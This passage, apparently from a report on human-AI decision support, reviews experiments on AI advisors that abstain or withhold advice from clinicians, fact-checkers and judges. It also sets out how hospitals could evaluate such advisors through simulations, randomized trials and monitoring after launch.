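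The diagnoses fit either explanation. When the AI deferred, clinicians made fewer false diagnoses but missed more real cases, so their accuracy hardly changed. They seem to have become more reluctant to diagnose the condition, but no worse at distinguishing patients who had it from those who didn't. However, neither change in errors was statistically significant, and diagnostic accuracy was the preregistered main outcome. The clinicians also always saw the patients without AI first, so tiredness could have contributed to the missed treatments, although it doesn't obviously explain why unnecessary treatments stayed level. The experiment is good evidence that a deferral message can affect decisions, but 11 percentage points is only a rough estimate of the effect.

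The increase appeared mainly among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice. Their missed treatments rose from 30% to 43%, compared with a rise from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had used one. Perhaps people learn with experience what an abstention means. However, the researchers did not test the difference between the groups for statistical significance, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

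Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they saw every score (1.20) or worked without AI (1.17). If cases that seem harder also take longer, the deferral message adds to the solving cost λ.

### Why a similar message helped people find animals

Bondi and colleagues found that telling people an AI has deferred can improve their decisions. They asked 198 online participants whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. Wind or heat often sets off the cameras, and a distant animal can be hard to spot. Each participant judged 80 photographs on which the AI had deferred. They saw a quarter of these with no message, a quarter with a message saying that the AI had deferred, a quarter with the AI's prediction, and a quarter with both the message and the prediction.

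| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% right | about 57% right |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% right | about 59% right |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was also right on exactly half. Telling participants that the AI had deferred improved their accuracy, but showing them its prediction reduced it.

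The predictions did harm because people followed the wrong ones more than the right ones. Without a message, a right prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People and the AI tended to struggle with the same photographs. Most people already agreed with the AI when it was right, so its prediction could add little, but people were close to guessing when it was wrong, which made them easier to sway. Hiding doubtful predictions may therefore matter most when the expert and the AI find the same cases hard, as they would with blurred scans.

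Bondi and colleagues think the message helped because people inferred that the photograph was difficult, and so concentrated harder. They did not record how long people took, so this is a guess. If they are right, the message raises both the expert's accuracy *e* and the solving cost λ. If a wrong decision counts as 100 minutes of effort, a gain of 3.5 percentage points in accuracy justifies up to 3.5 extra minutes per case.

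The two experiments compare the message with different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree. Jabbour and colleagues compare it with work done before the clinicians had heard of the AI. Bondi and colleagues compare it with photographs shown without a message to participants who already knew they were working with an AI. Introducing an AI may make people less accurate on the cases it leaves to them, and an explicit message may restore some of that accuracy. Neither experiment can test this, since Jabbour and colleagues had no group for whom the AI abstained without a message, and Bondi and colleagues had no group without AI.

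Jabbour and colleagues give another reason for the difference. The wildlife AI made only one prediction per photograph, so hiding that prediction left no others on the screen to draw people's attention. The tasks also differ in how much extra effort helps. Someone who looks at a photograph for longer may find a distant gazelle, but an ambiguous X-ray can stay ambiguous however long a doctor studies it.

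Overall accuracy can also hide the kind of change the clinicians showed. Half the photographs contained animals. If the message had made people miss five more animals in every 100 photographs but raise five fewer false alarms, their accuracy would have stayed the same. A hospital that tests a message should count misses and false alarms separately.

Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results will hold for other data, other uses or more expert users. However, when they tried the survey on two people who work with the Serengeti images, the deferral message helped both.

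A hospital that uses deferral should therefore measure *e* with the message on the screen. In the earlier example, the specialist got 80% of the hard scans right and λ was 0.18, so the AI should decide a scan alone when its confidence is at least 0.62. If the message lowered the specialist's accuracy by seven percentage points, as it may have done for the clinicians, the threshold would fall to 0.55. If it raised accuracy by 3.5 points, as it did for the photographs, the threshold would rise to about 0.66.

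### Promising to give only valuable advice

An abstention can also affect how the expert responds to the next piece of advice. An acceptance model fitted to an advisor that always gives advice would miss this effect, which Wolczynski and colleagues measured in their personal finance experiment. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the 455 who passed their checks. Each participant made eight decisions, such as how to invest retirement savings, and each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer, but they never learned whether they had been right.

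The researchers told 242 of the participants that the AI would make recommendations "only when they would be highly valuable to you". On two randomly chosen decisions from decisions 3 to 6, these participants saw only the words "No advice available." The other 213 were told to expect advice on every decision, and received it. On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, and the researchers counted how many people switched to it.

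The table separates the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest from the other 340.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who took the advice, last two decisions | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others who took the advice, last two decisions | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Self-rated experts' final answers right, decisions 3 to 6 | 85% | 82% |
| Others' final answers right, decisions 3 to 6 | 93% | 84% |
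| Self-rated experts' final answers right, last two decisions | 78% | 87% |
| Others' final answers right, last two decisions | 90% | 85% |

The difference between the two groups' reactions is statistically significant, but the fall in acceptance among the others is not significant on its own. Because the AI's advice was always good, withholding it lowered accuracy. Across all participants, 83% of final answers to decisions 3 to 6 were right when the AI sometimes abstained, compared with 91% when it always advised. On the last two decisions, the gain among the self-rated experts and the loss among the others nearly cancelled out, leaving the two conditions at 86% and 87%. Abstaining at random therefore did not improve accuracy on average. An advisor that withheld only weak advice would lose less accuracy while abstaining and might still keep experts willing to take its advice.

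Among the self-rated experts, the abstentions seem to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted the AI's advice. When their first answer was wrong, experts whose AI always gave advice took it 57% of the time before the two groups were treated differently and 41% of the time afterwards. For experts whose AI abstained, the rate rose from 61% to 67%.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort. On a five-point scale, the self-rated experts scored the effort of dealing with the advice at 2.1 when the AI sometimes abstained and 2.6 when it did not, while the others gave 2.8 in both cases. But the researchers estimate that lower effort raised the experts' acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, far less than the 15-point difference in the table. Participants also rated the effort after making all their decisions, so their ratings may partly reflect how they felt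 about the AI by then.

Pointless contradictions are another possible cause. Where one group saw "No advice available", the always-advised group was advised to switch, even from a good option. Over the first six decisions, the AI disagreed about three times with each person in the always-advised group and about once with each person in the other. The researchers found no sign that experts who had faced more disagreement became less receptive, but the always-advised group included only 55 experts. A hospital may not need to know which explanation is right, since a selective advisor would reduce both the effort and the pointless contradictions.

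The promise to participants was untrue, because the AI abstained at random. About 27% of this group's first answers to decisions 3 to 6 were wrong, so the AI's silence often followed a mistake. Participants who believed the instructions could reasonably have taken that silence to mean that the AI had nothing valuable to add and their answer was fine. If a hospital tells its specialists that the AI speaks only when its advice is valuable, it has to check how often the specialists are wrong when the AI is silent. The experiment tested only this explanation, so it can't show how people would react if the AI said it was unsure or gave no reason.

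### Withholding scores when people follow them too closely

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, argue that an AI should sometimes withhold even an accurate prediction. In their model, a mistake feels worse to a doctor if the AI had recommended the opposite. For example, a doctor who misses a disease after the AI warned of it may also face a lawsuit. People may also measure losses from the AI's recommendation, and they tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

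Suppose a missed disease and an unnecessary test are equally harmful, so that a doctor should order a test when the chance of disease is above 50%. If missing a disease feels twice as bad after overriding a warning, the doctor will order a test whenever the chance is above 33%. Patients whose chance is between 33% and 50% will then be tested even though the doctor's and the AI's evidence together is against testing.

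A score of 51% barely favours testing, but the doctor may still treat it as a warning and be afraid to override it. If the AI withholds the score, the doctor loses little information and can decide without that fear. At 90%, the doctor would probably order the test anyway, so the fear changes few decisions, and withholding the score would lose a lot of information.

One of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples illustrates the trade-off. The doctor and the AI have separate evidence, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and the true chance of disease is the average of the two. The AI doesn't know the doctor's evidence, so its scores range from 25% to 75%. If the doctor feels twice as bad about missing a disease after overriding a warning, it is best to withhold scores from about 40% to 60%. The table shows the resulting wrong decisions per 1,000 patients. Errors are common because the evidence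 is weak, and a doctor without the AI would make 375.

| | All scores shown | Scores of 40% to 60% withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor who fears overriding a warning | 349 | 340 |
| Doctor who weighs the scores correctly | 333 | 336 |

Withholding the middle scores removes about half of the errors caused by the doctor's fear. It slightly harms a doctor who has no such fear, because it takes away useful information.

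Adding a "don't know" option helps more when the AI otherwise says only "test" or "don't test". A doctor who sees "don't know" learns that the risk is in the middle range, which neither of the other answers conveys. In this case the abstention adds information as well as relieving the pressure to comply, so it can help even a doctor who weighs advice correctly.

The AI should withhold scores near 50% only if a missed disease and an unnecessary test are equally bad. If a missed disease is three times as bad, the doctor should test whenever the chance of disease is above 25%, and the AI should withhold scores around 25%.

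Chow's rule also rejects cases in the middle, but the width of that range depends on the penalty for a rejection, whereas in McLaughlin and Spiess's model it depends on how strongly people over-follow the AI. The argument doesn't apply to experts who give advice too little weight, such as the radiologists who left their AI tools' results out of their decisions, because withholding advice would only deprive them of information.

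The argument is also purely theoretical, and it assumes that when the AI is silent, the doctor takes the patient's risk to be the average of the withheld cases. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that silence can influence the doctor's decision if the withheld scores are mostly high or mostly low. If doctors instead take silence to mean that the disease is absent, as some of the clinicians treating respiratory failure may have done, the cases missed because a score of 55% was withheld could outnumber the unnecessary tests prevented.

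### Choosing between a blank, a message, a reason and evidence

The simplest choice is to show nothing when the AI has no advice. This works badly if the screen is also blank when the AI agrees with the specialist. In the running example, the AI agrees on 720 scans, contradicts the specialist on 80 and abstains on 200. If the screen shows only the contradictions, the specialist sees a blank screen on 920 scans and is right on 870 of them, or about 95%. But the specialist is right on 99% of the scans where the AI agrees and only 80% of those where it abstains. A display that distinguished agreement from abstention would let the specialist take a second look at the 200 uncertain scans, or show them to a colleague.

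The second look takes time even when the AI gives no advice. If the message makes the specialist spend one more minute on each of the 200 scans, the added 200 minutes count as much as two wrong decisions. The message is therefore worthwhile only if the extra attention prevents more than two errors.

An explicit message can also reveal the advice it is supposed to withhold. Suppose the AI confirms the answers it agrees with, shows its 50 strongest contradictions and displays "no advice" only on the 30 weakest. The specialist would soon learn that the message means disagreement, which reveals the AI's answer if the question is yes/no. The specialist would then spend time reconsidering those 30 scans, although the AI is right on only 10 of them.

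Using the same message for the 200 abstentions makes the 30 contradictions harder to recognise. A more reliable solution, which the earlier formula allows, is to show the AI the specialist's answer only after it has decided whether to give advice, so that its abstentions no longer depend on that answer.

Explaining why the AI abstained lets the specialist respond appropriately. If the image is blurred, the hospital can repeat the scan. If the scan is unlike anything in the AI's training data, the specialist should also be wary of the AI's other results for that patient. If the image is clear but the signs are ambiguous, a different test may help. "The model defers to you" doesn't tell the specialist which of these reasons applies. A message such as "Pneumonia not assessed; it may be present" might at least keep specialists from thinking the AI has ruled pneumonia out, but a hospital would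 have to test the wording on its own clinicians.

The AI can also show the evidence it has found and withhold its verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) with people who fact-checked sentences written by an AI. A second AI searched the web, selected quotations and judged whether each sentence was accurate. It was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, but on only about 60% of the 280 where its confidence was lowest. People working alone did better than that, so the researchers let people decide those 280.

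Ten groups of about 72 people each saw different parts of the AI's work on these difficult sentences. The group without help was right 69.3% of the time. The group that saw the search results and quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, was right 73.3% of the time. This was the only display that significantly improved accuracy.

Seeing the evidence without the AI's verdict raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79% when the verdict was right, and did not measurably reduce it when the verdict was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached about 85% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Another group saw an argument for each verdict and did no better than people without help.

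Several people voted on the 280 difficult sentences, and the AI decided the rest. Overall accuracy was 89.3% when the voters had no help and 91.3% when they saw the evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

A radiology advisor could also show the patient's earlier scans, or similar scans with known diagnoses, without giving an answer. The choice of evidence can still be misleading. If the AI displays five similar scans and all five show cancer, the specialist can probably infer its answer. Reading the evidence also takes time. If a wrong decision is considered as bad as spending 100 extra minutes, evidence that improves accuracy by four percentage points justifies up to four minutes of reading per case.

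The benefit of evidence may not last as people gain experience. Jain and colleagues ran a later round with people from the same pool, whose accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% of all sentences. Showing the evidence on the difficult sentences no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were without help.

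## Testing an advisor that withholds advice

A developer can measure an advisor's coverage and selective risk without showing its advice to anyone. But a hospital cares about the specialist's final decisions and time, and neither figure measures those.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases with α at 0.1, a specialist working alone makes 100 errors. One advisor gives advice on every case, while a selective advisor gives it on 300 and withholds it on the other 700.

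| | Wrong decisions | Contradictions | Cost of contradictions | Total team loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Always-on advisor | 85 | 240 | 24 | 109 |
| Selective advisor | 88 | 60 | 6 | 94 |
| Selective advisor, if silence causes errors | 95 | 60 | 6 | 101 |

The always-on advisor leaves the fewest errors but has the highest total loss. The selective advisor prevents almost as many errors with a quarter of the contradictions.

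In the last row, the specialist is slightly less careful when the AI is silent and makes one more error per hundred of those cases. The seven extra errors are enough to cancel the gain, yet coverage is still 30% and selective risk is unchanged. Both would also stay the same if the specialist ignored all the advice, which would bring the total to 106 errors. A risk-coverage curve therefore can't show whether an advisor is useful.

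### How the result depends on α

An advisor stops adding value when α reaches the number of errors it prevents divided by the number of contradictions. This threshold is 15/240, or about 0.06, for the always-on advisor and 12/60, or 0.2, for the selective one. If silence causes errors, the selective advisor's threshold falls to 5/60, or about 0.08. At 100 minutes per wrong decision, these thresholds equal about 6, 20 and 8 minutes of the specialist's time per contradiction, respectively.

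| Total team loss | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always-on advisor | 87.4 | 97 | 109 | 133 |
| Selective advisor | 88.6 | 91 | 94 | 100 |
| Selective advisor, if silence causes errors | 95.6 | 98 | 101 | 107 |

If withholding advice is harmless, the selective advisor is the best choice for any α between about 0.017 and 0.2, so a rough estimate of α is enough. If withholding advice causes the seven errors, the selective advisor is best only for α between about 0.056 and 0.083, and few hospitals could measure α that precisely.

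The number of errors prevented is also uncertain. If a trial gives an estimate of 12 but the data are compatible with anything from 4 to 20, the selective advisor's break-even α could be between 0.07 and 0.33. Reporting that range makes more sense than giving a single verdict.

These figures assume that the advisor doesn't change with α. In their tests of TeamRules, Wolczynski and colleagues trained a new advisor for each α, so it could contradict the expert less often when the penalty for contradiction was higher. A selective advisor that breaks even at α = 0.2 might add value there if it were retrained for that value.

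### What stored answers leave out

Developers usually start with a simulation, running the AI on old cases for which a specialist's decision is on record. Where the AI abstains, they keep the specialist's decision. Where it contradicts the specialist, they use an acceptance model to estimate the final decision. This is cheap and safe, and a developer can compare hundreds of thresholds. An advisor that adds no value even in the simulation probably isn't worth a trial.

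The simulation would give 88 errors for the selective advisor even if the true number were 95, because it uses decisions the specialist made before there was an AI. Its result is only reliable if people decide cases where the AI withholds advice as they would without AI. Jabbour and colleagues designed their clinician experiment to test this assumption, and found that it did not hold for missed treatments.

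Old records also can't show how long a specialist would have spent on contradictions that never happened, or how tired the specialist would have been afterwards. A developer who mixes answers from different times of day can't see the effect of ordinary tiredness either. Mou and colleagues studied people who had labelled simple photographs of animals and vehicles online. The accuracy of nine who passed the attention checks still fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

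### When the acceptance model is wrong

The simulation also depends on the acceptance model, which may be wrong. When Wolczynski and colleagues made this model less accurate in their 2022 tests of TeamRules, the search for rules no longer focused on the cases where the expert would take advice, and the benefit shrank. In settings where TeamRules had a larger potential benefit, it could still help with a less accurate model.

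The 2024 paper tested a different problem, similar to a specialist starting to respond differently to advice after the hospital has trained the advisor. Wolczynski and colleagues trained one advisor for heart disease, kept it fixed, and paired it with simulated experts whose responses to advice differed increasingly from the acceptance model. The advisor added less value as the mismatch grew. The added value was sometimes negative, mainly where contradicting the expert carried a high penalty and the expert left little room for improvement.

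Each advisor was tested on a separate set of old cases and discarded if it left the expert worse off, which prevented those losses. In most settings this check changed nothing, because the advisor was still helping.

A real hospital would need enough cases for this check. Only 87 patients in the heart disease data were set aside for it. Suppose advice changes a tenth of a specialist's decisions and the advisor adds two errors per 100 patients. With 87 patients, the advisor would still appear to help roughly one time in four. With 801 cases, the number set aside in the loan data, that would happen less than 5% of the time.

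### A trial with four groups

To find out how specialists react to silence, a hospital has to observe them with the advisor. It can do this safely on old scans with known diagnoses, by randomly assigning specialists to four groups:

- The expert works alone.
- The AI gives advice on every case.
- The AI gives selective advice, with a message when it abstains.
- The AI gives selective advice, with no message when it abstains.

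Comparing either selective group with the experts working alone measures the value that selective advice adds. Comparing the two selective groups isolates the effect of the message. The results of the group that always gets advice, on the cases where the selective groups got none, show whether the AI was right to withhold it.

The hospital should run the selective advisor in the background for all four groups, so that it knows which cases the advisor would withhold advice on in each. It can then compare errors on those same cases with and without an AI. If the advisor takes the specialist's first judgment into account, it may withhold advice on different cases in different groups, and the hospital should then rely more on each group's total errors.

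For each case, the hospital needs to record the specialist's first judgment and final decision, the type of any error, and the time spent actively working on the case before and after any advice. It should assign each specialist, rather than each case, to a group, because people learn what an AI's silence means from repeated experience.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested a selective advisor on real patients. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, gave about half of its clinicians a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during visits. The tool showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and, for a serious one, a red alert that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

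The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. When staff called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

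The benefit grew after an initial period, once Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool, so a short trial might have underestimated it. With only two groups, the comparison measures the effect of the whole system and can't separate errors that the red alerts prevented from any that the green ticks caused.

### How many cases a trial needs

For two groups of equal size with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of cases needed in each is roughly

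7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Change in error rate | Cases in each group |
|---|---|
| From 10% to 9% | 13,500 |
| From 10% to 8% | 3,200 |
| From 10% to 5% | 430 |

Detecting a one-point change therefore requires about 27,000 cases for two groups and 54,000 for four. The harm from silence is even harder to detect. If the error rate rises from 10% to 11% on cases where the AI is silent, the trial needs about 14,700 such cases per group to show it. When the AI is silent on 70% of cases, that requires 21,000 cases per group.

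Assigning specialists rather than individual cases to groups again raises the number of cases needed, because cases read by the same specialist are not independent. If differences between specialists account for 1% of the variation in errors and each specialist reads 200 cases, the trial needs about three times as many cases. Measuring each specialist's accuracy beforehand offsets part of this increase.

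Few hospitals could run such a trial alone, but they can choose cases that provide more information. Jabbour and colleagues made sure that the AI's prediction was likely to mislead clinicians in half of the cases they treated with its help. This gave the researchers more data on how clinicians respond when the AI withholds advice, although clinicians who see an abstention in half of their cases may respond differently from those who rarely see one.

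A pilot also helps. Before their personal finance experiment, Wolczynski and colleagues tested the instructions on 360 people and ran a pilot with 113 more to decide how many participants they needed. Before the experiment began, they also set the rules for excluding participants.

### Withholding advice at random during use

Once the advisor is in use, the hospital can't learn how much its advice helps by comparing cases where it gave advice with cases where it withheld it. A good advisor contradicts the specialist where mistakes are likely, so those cases will have more errors even if the advice helps.

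The test can instead hide a random half of the contradictions, which also lets us measure reconciliation time. Suppose the specialist was wrong at first in 30 of the selective advisor's 60 contradictions and, when shown the advice, adopts 15 of the 30 right recommendations and 3 of the 30 wrong ones. The final error rate would be 50% with the advice hidden and 30% with it shown. The difference, 0.2 errors per contradiction, is also the α at which the advice stops being worthwhile.

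This takes far fewer cases than a full trial because it leaves out the cases in which the advice could make no difference. Preventing ten errors per 1,000 cases lowers the overall error rate by one percentage point, but the error rate on these 60 contradictions by about 17. The hospital could detect that larger drop with about 270 contradictions, which would arise in roughly 4,500 cases.

Hidden contradictions should look the same to the specialist as any other silence. The method still can't measure how silence affects the specialist, because the specialist knows in every case that an AI is running. Measuring that effect requires the group that works alone.

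Randomization also helps when nobody learns whether some decisions were right. A hospital does a biopsy when the specialist suspects cancer, so it soon learns of false alarms but may not learn of a missed cancer for years. Suppose it shows specialists the advice for 1,000 randomly chosen patients and hides it for another 1,000. With advice, specialists find 60 cancers and raise 72 false alarms. Without it, they find 50 and raise 70. The two groups should contain about the same number of cancers, so specialists with advice missed about ten fewer. Subtracting the two extra false alarms, advice prevented about eight errors overall, even though the number of missed cancers is unknown.

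In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) prove that this works in general, provided the advice affects the outcome only through the decision. They used the method to study bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either requires a cash deposit or releases the person without one. Nobody can observe how a person who had to pay a deposit would have behaved if released without one.

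A risk-assessment formula recommended for or against cash bail, and chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation. Judges made the recommended decision in 70% of the 943 cases where they hadn't seen it and 76% of the 948 where they had, but their decisions did not become significantly more accurate. The formula alone did worse than the judges, largely because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat acceptance of an advisor's recommendations as proof that they improve decisions.

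The trial can't rule out a small effect. With groups of this size and an error rate of 10%, even a trial that observed every outcome would reliably detect only changes of at least about four percentage points. Small effects may well be typical in courts, since *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that AI has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

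Hiding advice from a doctor is acceptable only if there is real doubt about whether it helps. If a hospital has good evidence that its strongest warnings prevent missed cancers, it should show them all. Contradictions close to the threshold are better candidates for withholding. With *r* at 0.5 and α at 0.1, advice with a 55% to 65% chance of being right raises or lowers the expected loss by at most 0.05 of a wrong decision, so patients lose little if the AI withholds it.

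The hospital can reduce the risk further by recording the specialist's decision and then revealing the hidden advice before anyone acts on that decision. It should also have an ethics committee approve the plan, as Penda did for its study, and decide in advance when to stop the test.

### Warning signs after the launch

A hospital also needs to notice when an advisor that passed its tests begins to fail.

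| Warning sign | Likely fault | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists accept fewer contradictions | Too much weak advice, or specialists tired of weighing it | Whether the rejected advice was right |
| Each contradiction takes longer | Advice that arrives too late or is hard to verify | When the advice appears, and whether cases have become harder |
| Errors rise on silent cases | Specialists rely on the AI to catch mistakes, or the threshold is too strict | First judgments, and the advice the AI withheld |
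| Contradictions concentrate in one patient group | The AI performs badly on that group | How often those contradictions are right |

Penda saw the first problem during testing, when the tool raised alerts too readily and clinicians began to ignore them. Many of the red alerts concerned details missing from a patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required far more note-taking than the clinics could manage, so Penda adjusted the threshold to trigger fewer alerts.

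Acceptance can also fall because the specialist has improved. During the Penda study, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, apparently because clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes behind the alerts. In the example with 60 contradictions, the specialist accepts 18, or 30%. If the specialist learns to avoid 15 of the 30 errors, 45 contradictions remain, and the advisor is wrong in 30 of them. A specialist who is as good as before at telling right advice from wrong will now accept about 23%. The advisor needs retraining, even though the specialist is as willing to listen as before.

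A fall in acceptance may also be due to chance. To detect a drop from 30% to 20%, the hospital needs about 290 contradictions from each period, or nearly 5,000 cases. It should also compare similar contradictions. When Wolczynski and colleagues tracked acceptance over time in the finance experiment, they counted only cases where the person's first answer was wrong, because the kind of advice people received after a correct first answer changed during the experiment.

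Time per contradiction may rise because the advice comes too late. Penda at first considered checking a visit only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to take them back. Penda avoided this by running the check as the clinician finished each part of the notes.

If errors rise on cases where the AI is silent, the specialists' first judgments can help explain why. If those judgments have become less accurate on all cases, specialists are probably counting on the AI to catch their mistakes. If the judgments are as accurate as before but specialists have stopped taking a second look when the AI is silent, the message probably needs to change. If the AI's withheld answers would have corrected many of the errors, the threshold may be too strict.

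Contradictions concentrated in one group can be a sign of success, as when TeamRules mostly questioned the overconfident heart specialist's decisions about women, but they are a problem if the specialist was usually right. The hospital should also check how the advice changes decisions in each group, because equal numbers of contradictions can have unequal effects. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the Wisconsin trial, found tentative evidence that the recommendations made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men the formula rated as risky. This appeared to widen an existing gap between the sexes, which the overall error rate would not have revealed.
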